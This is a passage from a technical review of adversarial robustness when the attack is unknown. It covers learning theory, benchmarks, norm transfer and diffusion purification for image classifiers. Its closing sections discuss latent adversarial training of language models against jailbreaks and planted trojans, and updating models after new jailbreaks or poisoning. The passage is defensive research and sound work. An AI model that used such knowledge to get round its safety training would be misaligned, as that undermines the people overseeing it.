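A few more examples would solve this small case. For a learner that sees $m$ examples, Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ images and include one classifier for each possible choice of $m$ images on which to be flawed. The data are drawn from only $2m$ of the images, so one classifier is robust on all of the data. But the learner has seen at most half of those $2m$ images and must guess which of the images it hasn't seen are outside the data. For any proper learner, some distribution leads to a worst-case error rate above 1/8 with probability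 at least 1/7. Combining the constructions for every $m$ produces a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, so it is easy to learn when there is no attacker. It is also easy to defend if the learner may return a classifier from outside the class. In the small version, no two classifiers share a flaw, so a majority vote of the three classifiers labels every input correctly. Montasser and colleagues proved that such "improper" learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any known perturbation set. They left open whether the neural network classes people use have the same gap between proper and improper learning.

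Their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with $V$. Two papers from 2026 removed this exponential growth by training many robust classifiers on random samples of the training data and taking a majority vote: Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. In the realisable case, the number of examples needed is now

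$$O\Big(\frac{V+\log(1/p)}{\tau}\Big)$$

This guarantee matches ordinary PAC learning up to a constant factor, however large the perturbation set is. Hanneke and Shaeiri take a vote among classifiers trained on random subsets of the training data, where each subset includes each example with probability one half. A classifier trained on a subset that contains an example classifies all of that example's perturbations correctly, so only classifiers trained without the example can vote wrongly on them. They prove that if each example is left out in turn and the vote is retrained on the rest, an attack can succeed on at most $60V$ of the left-out examples, however many training examples there are.

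These bounds are for the hardest data distribution, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still require more data than ordinary learning. The 2019 paper cites a mixture of two Gaussians for which ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square root of the input dimension. The vote can also require a lot of computation. Montasser shows that for some classes, a learner that uses robust training as a black box must run it at least $2^{V+1}-1$ times, or 2,047 times for $V=10$.

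Both voting methods train each classifier against the known perturbation set. If the learner has only clean examples and the set could be anything, no method works in general. In Tramèr and Boneh's example with one strong feature and many weak ones, a classifier can resist the L-infinity attack or the L1 attack, but not both. The clean examples are the same in either case, so the learner can't use them to determine which attack to prepare for.

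### Learning from contact with attacks

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study a learner that does not know the perturbation set but can interact with attacks. Their bounds depend on the Littlestone dimension, $\mathrm{Lit}$, of the class of classifiers. In the setting that defines it, a learner labels inputs one at a time and sees the correct label after each. $\mathrm{Lit}$ is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best such learner to make if some classifier in the class is always right.

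A threshold classifier labels a number according to whether it exceeds a cut-off. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, a learner can halve the remaining possibilities each time it is wrong, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous line, an opponent can force mistakes forever, although the VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

In the realisable case, the guarantees are:

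| What the learner has | Guarantee | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | None in general | |
| A fixed attack procedure | Low error against that procedure | About $\mathrm{Lit}\cdot\log(\mathrm{Lit}/p)/\tau$ examples and attacks |
| A real attacker | At most $\mathrm{Lit}$ successful attacks in total | The correct label after each prediction |
| A perfect attack oracle | Low worst-case error over the whole set | About $(\mathrm{Lit}+\log(1/p))/\tau$ examples and $\mathrm{Lit}$ times as many queries |

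A perfect attack oracle takes any classifier and labelled example, and either returns a perturbation that causes an error or confirms that none exists. The simplest algorithm works like this:

1. It submits the current classifier and a training example to the oracle.
2. If the oracle returns a harmful perturbation, the algorithm updates the classifier on that perturbation and its correct label.
3. It continues through the training examples, starting again at the end, until the classifier survives a complete pass.

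Each harmful perturbation counts as a mistake by the online learner, so the algorithm updates at most $\mathrm{Lit}$ times. The final classifier therefore depends on only a few of the examples, which is why its robustness carries over to new inputs.

Montasser and colleagues also give an algorithm for which the number of examples needed depends only on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, a related measure with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. The number of queries it needs is exponential in those two dimensions. The voting method from 2026 reduces this to a polynomial, still multiplied by $\mathrm{Lit}$.

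The dependence on $\mathrm{Lit}$ is partly unavoidable. For threshold classifiers, the number of queries must grow in proportion to $\mathrm{Lit}$ even if the learner knows the clean data distribution exactly, because it must still identify which of many possible perturbation sets the attacker uses. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension can't be learned this way without further assumptions.

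If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the simple approach guarantees only a worst-case error rate of about twice the lowest in the class. If the best classifier errs on 10% of inputs under attack, the defender could end up with one that errs on just over 20%. A second algorithm removes the factor of two, but its bound on queries is exponential in the number of examples.

A perfect oracle is a strong assumption, because someone has to program the unknown set into it and it must never miss a harmful perturbation. PGD can miss them. With an imperfect attack procedure, the learner can keep updating until one classifier survives a long run of attacks on fresh examples. If $\mathrm{Lit}=10$ and both $\tau$ and $p$ are 5%, surviving 106 attacks in a row is enough, and the whole process takes at most 1,166 attacks. But the guarantee covers only that procedure, and only if it doesn't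 change after training. A better search of the same set may still defeat the classifier. The method that avoids needing $\mathrm{Lit}$ examples doesn't work with an imperfect procedure, because it relies on the oracle never missing a harmful perturbation.

The bound on successful attacks holds even if the attacker changes methods at any time. The learner sees each submitted input, predicts its label, then learns the correct label and updates. This setting suits a service that can review its errors and update its classifier quickly. The bound limits the number of successful attacks, but not the harm each one does or when the last one will occur.

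For a neural network, the bound can also be too large to be useful. A network with 11 million parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{352{,}000{,}000}$ classifiers. Its Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, so the bound may guarantee only that no more than 352 million attacks can succeed.

### Knowing a family that contains the set

Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that the defender knows a family of sets containing the true perturbation set, but not which member it is. If the sets in the family are nested, like L2 balls of different radii, clean examples are enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension in the realisable case. The learner finds the largest set for which some classifier makes no errors on the training examples under attack, and treats it as the true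 one. This set can't be smaller than the true set, because a perfect classifier exists for the true set.

This covers a defender who knows the norm but not the budget, as long as the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Lechner and colleagues show that without such a classifier, learning from clean examples can be impossible even for nested sets. One classifier may be best at a small budget and another at a large budget, and the defender can't tell from clean examples which budget the attacker has. A perfect attack oracle solves this problem for nested sets, and also for a finite number of nested families, such as L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls of unknown radius. Unlike the 2021 results, the oracle results hold even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

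Letting the classifier abstain makes some hypothesis classes learnable for every possible perturbation set, without any queries. Suppose the training examples for a threshold classifier show that the cut-off lies between 0.40 and 0.42. The learner abstains between these values and predicts a label elsewhere, where all thresholds consistent with the examples agree. If one of these thresholds is right on every perturbed input, every label the learner predicts under attack is also right. Clean inputs rarely fall in the gap, and more examples narrow it.

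Lechner and colleagues don't count abstaining on a perturbed input as an error. This is reasonable if a person can check those inputs, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering may succeed every time. The method also needs the region of disagreement to shrink quickly as the learner sees more examples, which doesn't happen for every class.

### A bound on the extra loss from an unforeseen attack

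A defender who has no attacks to query can still train on one perturbation set and hope that this helps with another. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied when this hope is justified. They call the set used in training the source, $S$, and the attacker's set the target, $T$. The attacker is unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more.

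They split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier. The variation of the features over a set $N$ is the largest distance between the features of two perturbed versions of the same input, averaged over inputs:

$$\nu(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a,b\,\in\,N(x)}\big\|h(a)-h(b)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Writing $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the worst-case risks over the two sets, they prove that

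$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\nu(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The proof compares the worst perturbation in $T$ with the worst in $S$. Both belong to $T$, so their features differ by at most the largest feature distance over $T$. Multiplying that distance by $\sigma$ and $\rho$ gives an upper bound on the difference in loss.

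In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues use as features the network's final scores before they are converted to probabilities. For cross-entropy, $\rho\sigma$ is then $\sqrt2$. If the scores vary by 0.5 on average over the target, the extra loss is at most 0.71. Even with this small variation, the bound allows the correct label's probability to fall from 90% to 44%.

The defender can't measure variation over an unknown target, so the bound is useful only if small variation on the source implies small variation on the target. Dai and colleagues express this condition as an expansion function $s$, which is increasing, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies

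$$\nu(h,T)\le s\big(\nu(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the defender might train. If the source contains only the clean input, its variation is always zero, and no such function exists unless the features are severely restricted. For linear features with a limit on how unevenly they stretch different directions, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists from one norm ball to its union with another. Doubling the radius of a ball, for example, doubles the variation.

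Neural networks have no such guarantee. A flexible enough network could keep its features constant for pixel changes up to 8/255 and change them completely at 9/255. This is a practical concern, since the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network dropped sharply when perturbations were just larger than those allowed in training.

Dai and colleagues looked for an expansion function in practice by measuring 315 saved versions of a standard network for each of two sources. In all four source-target pairs they tried, variation on the target stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. The pairs involved only L-infinity and L2 balls, so the results provide little evidence about rotations or fog.

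### Variation regularisation

If an expansion function exists, the defender can reduce variation on the target by reducing it on the source, without knowing either the target or the function. Variation regularisation adds a penalty for this to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f_\theta(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

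PGD approximates the second maximum by updating two perturbed copies of the image together to push their features apart. TRADES instead compares a perturbed image with the clean one.

The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 for a standard network trained on an L2 budget of 0.5 or an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each target includes the source, so an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both. The last column also includes a recolouring attack.

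| Source and penalty | Clean | Source | L-infinity 12/255 | L2 budget 1 | Bending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, none | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2, $\lambda=1$ | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| L-infinity, none | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L-infinity, $\lambda=0.5$ | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

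The penalty helps most against bending, which the theorem for norm balls doesn't cover. It slightly raises accuracy on the source but lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points with L2 training and 9.9 with L-infinity training. For a larger network, accuracy under all the attacks rose from 1.10% to 14.72%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.93% to 72.73%. A stronger penalty generally increases both the gain in robustness and the loss of clean accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't measure whether the gain justifies the loss.

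The penalty reduced clean accuracy less when Dai and colleagues added it to perceptual adversarial training. With the smaller of two perceptual budgets, accuracy under the worst of four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. But accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks each fell by about seven points. With the larger budget, accuracy under the four attacks rose by only one point, but accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%.

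*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives a later bound on the difference in loss between any two attacks, which holds even if the target perturbation set doesn't contain the source set. The bound adds together how far each attack can move the network's scores from their clean values, with an allowance for sampling error. One of those distances depends on the unknown attack, so the defender can't calculate the bound in advance.

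They use the bound to adapt a classifier as the defender discovers new attacks. After initial training, they train it for another 10 passes over the data whenever a new attack appears, and penalise large changes in the scores so that it keeps its earlier robustness. Across a sequence of L2, bending and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst attack by 5.48 points. The defender accepts a higher loss for a limited time after each discovery.

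### The price of not knowing the set

When the set is entirely unknown, each of these guarantees requires either access to attacks or an assumption that links the set to something the defender knows. Learning with abstention comes closest to an exception, but it assumes that the class contains a classifier that is correct on every perturbed input. The results from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of examples and queries and relax the required relation between source and target, but they still depend on access to attacks or a linking assumption.

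The bank whose cheque reader fails on tilted cheques could have staff correct every misread cheque. If some classifier in the reader's class can read all the cheques, these corrections limit the total number of failures, but they can't prevent the first ones. Without corrections, the bank would have to assume that a reader trained to withstand faint pixel changes can also read tilted cheques. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, however, L-infinity training against such pixel changes made the classifier more vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

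## Does robustness carry over to attacks not seen in training?

Researchers measure whether robustness carries over to unseen attacks by training classifiers against some attacks and testing them on others, because a defender can't tell this from clean examples. A poor result shows that robustness does not carry over to the held-out attack, but a good result is weaker evidence because a real attacker may use an attack that the test also left out.

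### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark to measure robustness to attacks not seen in training. The paper's 2023 revision expanded the benchmark from six attacks to eight, and the scores below come from that revision unless stated otherwise.

Each attack has a function $A$ that turns a clean image $x$ and a list of control values $\delta$ into an altered image. Its perturbation set is

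$$S_A(x)=\{A(x,\delta):\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_A\}$$

where $p$ is 2 or infinity. In the snow attack, for instance, the control values set the brightness of individual snowflakes. PGD searches over these values instead of the pixels, much as it searched over codes in Wong and Kolter's learned sets, except that here people wrote the function by hand. The limit applies to the control values, so the pixels can change a great deal.

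The other seven attacks overlay wood-grain rings, striped "Gabor" noise or coloured polygons (kaleidoscope), shift the colour channels in horizontal bands (glitch), merge pixels into blocks, warp the image (elastic), or change its JPEG-compressed form. A defender must not train on any of the eight attacks, and must let the attacker compute gradients through the whole defence. The defender can use eleven more attacks for tuning.

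The benchmark's score is unforeseen adversarial accuracy, or UA2, the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$$

UA2 uses the worst perturbation the search finds within each set, then averages over the sets. This corresponds to an attacker who picks a kind of attack at random and then optimises it. The equal weights are a convention, not an estimate of how often real attackers would use each kind.

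Most of the altered images still fit their original labels. Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to choose the right label from a list, and participants chose correctly for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worst on the glitch attack, at 80.2%.

Attacks are much stronger when their control values are optimised rather than random. With random values, an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was 55.2% accurate on average, while one trained on L2 attacks was 43.2% accurate. With optimised values, the two scored 1.6% and 13.9%. A defender who tested only with random snow and warping would have chosen the ordinary network, which is weaker against optimised attacks. Gradients also matter more here than they did for rotations, which have only a few parameters. In one comparison, the network scored 74.1% against a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2%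 against the gradient search.

### What the average hides

These are some of the ImageNet results, with the highest and lowest accuracy under any one of the eight attacks:

| Classifier | Clean | UA2 | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 6.3% (wood) | 0.0% (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 23.9% (wood) | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
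| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% (JPEG) | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 39.1% (elastic) | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% (JPEG) | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 46.2% (kaleidoscope) | 14.2% (snow) |

An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks will do at least as well as the best of them, so the last column is an upper bound on accuracy against that attacker. By this measure, L-infinity and L2 training hardly help a ResNet-50.

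Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training, but the L2-trained ResNet-50 has higher average accuracy only because of the JPEG attack. Under that attack, it was 39.7% accurate, compared with 6.9% for the L-infinity-trained network. Averaged over the other seven attacks, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 10.2% and 10.4%.

Older evidence suggests that strong L-infinity training can reduce robustness to other attacks. In the original version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored each classifier's accuracy under an attack relative to that of the best network trained on that attack, with 100 meaning equal accuracy. On ImageNet-100, increasing the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the L-infinity score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score on six unforeseen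 attacks from 42.3 to 37.5.

DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images and was never trained on an attack, has the highest score in the table. It is also a much larger network than ResNet-50, so the table doesn't separate the effects of training and size. Two generations of the ConvNeXt design can be compared at the same size, 198 million parameters. The older one scored 10.6%, and the newer one, which adds self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and a new normalisation layer, scored 19.1%.

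DINOv2's score of 27.7% may be too high, though. Under ordinary PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, it kept 15.3% accuracy. Two of the attacks in AutoAttack reduced that to 0.0%, even at half the budget. The same two attacks lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. PGD is evidently poor at finding DINOv2's errors, and all eight attacks in the benchmark rely on PGD. A better search over snowflakes or polygons might therefore lower DINOv2's score considerably.

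### Methods meant to generalise

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested methods that might improve on training with a single norm. The results come from two datasets, and scores can't be compared between them.

| Dataset and training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity at 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity at 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10: L2 at 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
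| CIFAR-10: noise generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity at 4/255, with 50 million synthetic images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet-100: L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet-100: perceptual training | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet-100: perceptual training with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PixMix mixes training images with complex pictures such as fractals. Adding it to L-infinity training raised the score on unseen attacks by 7.8 points and clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On its own, with a smaller network, PixMix scored only 15.0%. Three of the test attacks also lay patterns over the image, so PixMix may prepare a classifier for them without breaking the rule against training on them.

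Two of the reported gains are smaller against better baselines. Madaan and colleagues report in their main text that their noise generator, which learns noise that makes training more effective, gives an improvement from 21.4% to 51.1%. The 21.4% baseline is one L2-trained network, but another L2-trained network in the same paper scored 45.8%, which reduces the gain from 29.7 points to 5.3. Ordinary L-infinity training on 50 million synthetic images did as well as the generator and had higher clean accuracy.

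Perceptual training replaces the norm ball with a bound on distance in a network's features. The main text reports that it raised accuracy on attacked images from 22.6% to 26.2%, but the appendix lists an L2-trained network at 25.0%, and the gain over that network is only 1.2 points. Adding variation regularisation, which penalises differences between the features of perturbed copies of an image, raised accuracy by another 3.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The best of these ImageNet-100 classifiers still misclassified about seven in ten attacked images on average.

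### Training on one norm and testing on another

Even a change of norm can defeat a defence. Scionis and colleagues tested classifiers under norms that they had not trained on. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the largest of their attack combinations:

| Trained on | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
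| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three norms | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| Changes to a limited number of pixels | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn four pixels from black to white. L-infinity training at 8/255 never includes such a change, and the first classifier's accuracy falls to 10.4% under this attack. Apart from one classifier that failed under every norm, the eleven CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on L-infinity attacks had similar accuracy under L1 attacks, between 4.4% and 15.4%.

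The classifier in the last row trained on sparse changes, but an L1 attacker can also use the same budget of 12 to change nearly all of the 3,072 values by 1/255 each.

In this table, the L2-trained classifier does better under every norm than the one trained on all three. The two classifiers come from different research groups with different training recipes, so this doesn't prove that L2 training is the better method. An L2 attacker can spread changes out or concentrate them, which may be why L2 training prepares a classifier for both of the other norms.

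On ImageNet, too, classifiers trained on the same norm can differ in how well their robustness carries over to other norms. One classifier trained on L-infinity attacks had 51.3% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 31.3% under L2 and 40.7% under L1. Another, also trained on L-infinity attacks, had 29.7%, 1.0% and 1.9%, respectively.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a smaller drop in accuracy from changing norms. Across ten L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. This figure is hard to rely on because the abstract describes it as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, which is 11.2 points in the results section, and because only one attack covers the L1 norm. For the eleven L-infinity-trained classifiers in Scionis et al., accuracy fell by 36 to 59 points from L-infinity to L1, so *AUTO-ART* probably used weaker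 attacks or smaller perturbation budgets.

### Purifying inputs with diffusion models

DiffPure, a purification method from 2022, adds Gaussian noise to the input image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and classifies the restored image. Unlike randomised smoothing, it doesn't certify robustness. The diffusion model trains only on clean images, so the defender doesn't have to choose an attack to train against. This made purification look promising against unforeseen attacks.

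Better tests have lowered the early estimates of robustness. DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later experiments found this figure too high, and that accuracy fell to 16.8% in a white-box test that removed the protection of random noise. That test is harsher than most real attacks, because a defender can draw fresh noise after the attacker has submitted the image.

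The main problem was that an attacker needs the gradient through every step of the purifier, which takes so much computation that early evaluations approximated it. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments in which one common approximation overstated robustness. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), Dou, Gao and colleagues measured 78.5% accuracy for DiffPure when the attack used approximate gradients and 42.2% when it used exact ones. The two tests used different classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 36-point gap.

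Such tests take a lot of compute, which helps explain why the high figures lasted. *Keep It Real* describes two attempts to attack a diffusion purifier. The first trained another network to imitate the purifier, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The second used gradients through the entire defence and took two days on two GPUs for 64 images. After 100 steps, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because the purifier's output varies from run to run and sometimes causes a misclassification.

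A majority vote over several purified copies does not seem to solve the problem. *DiffBreak*, a 2025 paper by Kassis and colleagues that Talluri reviews, found that purification with such a vote still fails when the attacker uses correct gradients.

Dou and colleagues propose a newer purifier and tested it on norms that it had not trained on. It relies on a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Adversarial perturbations make this reconstruction worse. The defence works as follows:

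1. It measures the reconstruction error of the submitted image.
2. It computes how small changes to the pixels would affect that error.
3. It changes the pixels slightly to lower the error, within a fixed limit.
4. It repeats these steps and then passes the result to the classifier.

Here the defender changes the image to undo the attacker's damage, like PGD in reverse. The strongest version uses a diffusion model for reconstruction and was trained further with a classification loss and L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 62.1% under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, 73.6% under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 65.1% under L1 attacks with a budget of 12. DiffPure's accuracy was 60.8% under the same L2 attacks and 44.3% under the same L1 attacks.

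If the L1 figure is accurate, it is a large improvement over the 10.4% that Scionis and colleagues measured for an L-infinity-trained classifier at the same budget. But the figure may be too high, because gradient searches can miss harmful L1 perturbations, as they did on Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier. Under L-infinity attacks, AutoAttack left the new purifier with 75.8% accuracy, 14 points more than PGD did, so at least one standard test misses many of the purifier's errors.

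Dou and colleagues designed an attack against their defence that tries to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. This attack was weaker than PGD with exact gradients. Given what happened to DiffPure, the 65.1% needs confirmation from researchers trying to break the defence. The purifier is also slow, taking about 30 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images.

A purifier can treat L1 and L2 perturbations as a kind of noise. But an image of a tilted cheque may already look natural, so a purifier that makes images look more natural won't necessarily straighten it.

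### Perturbing a language model's activations

Adversarial training on text has a similar weakness, since a developer can only train on the kinds of harmful input that someone has already thought of. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training as a way round this. It perturbs the model's activations, the internal values that it computes from the input, instead of the input itself. If $h_\theta$ stands for the layers up to a chosen point and $g_\theta$ for the rest of the network, the objective is

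$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Many different inputs may cause a failure through similar internal states, so training against those states could prevent the failure without anyone finding the inputs. Casper and colleagues tried this on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with adversarial training on inputs, it usually improved both performance on clean data and robustness to kinds of attack not used in training. It also helped remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted during training and set off by a particular trigger.

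Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues aimed the perturbations at specific harmful behaviours. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) with far less computation than a leading alternative. In this version, the developer must name the behaviour to prevent but doesn't need examples of the inputs that cause it, which is an advantage when harmful outputs are easier to list than harmful inputs.

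The developer still chooses a perturbation set, in this case a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the activations at one layer. The method does not guarantee that an unforeseen input will keep the activations inside this ball. The evidence for robustness to unseen attacks so far consists of tests on held-out attacks, as it does for image classifiers.

### Updating after each new attack

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw a different conclusion from the poor results on unforeseen attacks. They cite a benchmark in which the best defence had 3.3% accuracy under the worst attack, and argue that a single fixed model is unlikely to resist every future attack. Researchers should therefore design defences that can recover quickly. They call this property adversarial resilience and define it by four conditions:

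- The error on attacks that have appeared before stays below a limit $\delta_k$.
- The error on a new attack stays below a looser limit $\delta_u$, where $\delta_u\ge\delta_k$.
- Within a time $\Delta t$ of the new attack's appearance, an updated model brings the error on it below $\delta_k$.
- The error on clean inputs stays below its own limit throughout.

Ordinary robustness is the special case with no updates. The definition suits systems whose operators can observe attacks and change the model, such as filters for harmful posts. It also suits jailbreaks, because developers can patch a model once they know of a jailbreak that works.

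The third condition is hard to meet. The defender sees only the altered inputs, without their labels or clean originals, and most robust training methods need at least one of these. A detector could send suspicious inputs to people for labelling, but the detector would also have to be robust. The defender may have only a few examples of the new attack, while robust training normally needs many. An attacker who knows that the defender trains on submitted inputs can also submit misleading ones to damage the next model (poisoning). Training on a new attack can also reduce a model's robustness to old ones.

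Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender finds out what the new perturbation set is, for example from a published paper or an internal security team. The defender can then generate attacked versions of the original training data. These examples have known labels, and no outsider has poisoned them. The 2025 retraining method of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues addresses this easier problem.

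In the easier version, the time limit starts only when the defender learns of the attack. Until then, the defender only has to meet the looser limit $\delta_u$, however long the attacker has been using the method. The harm from relying on updates depends on how many people the attacker reaches before the update arrives. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with a new method, 80% of them succeed, and the defender needs five days to notice and retrain. By the time the update arrives, 4,000 attempts have succeeded.

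A spam filter's users can delete 4,000 unwanted emails, but updating a face-recognition check on bank accounts does nothing for customers whose accounts attackers have already entered. For such a system, $\delta_u$ matters more than $\Delta t$, and lowering $\delta_u$ requires robustness to unforeseen attacks, which current training methods mostly fail to provide.
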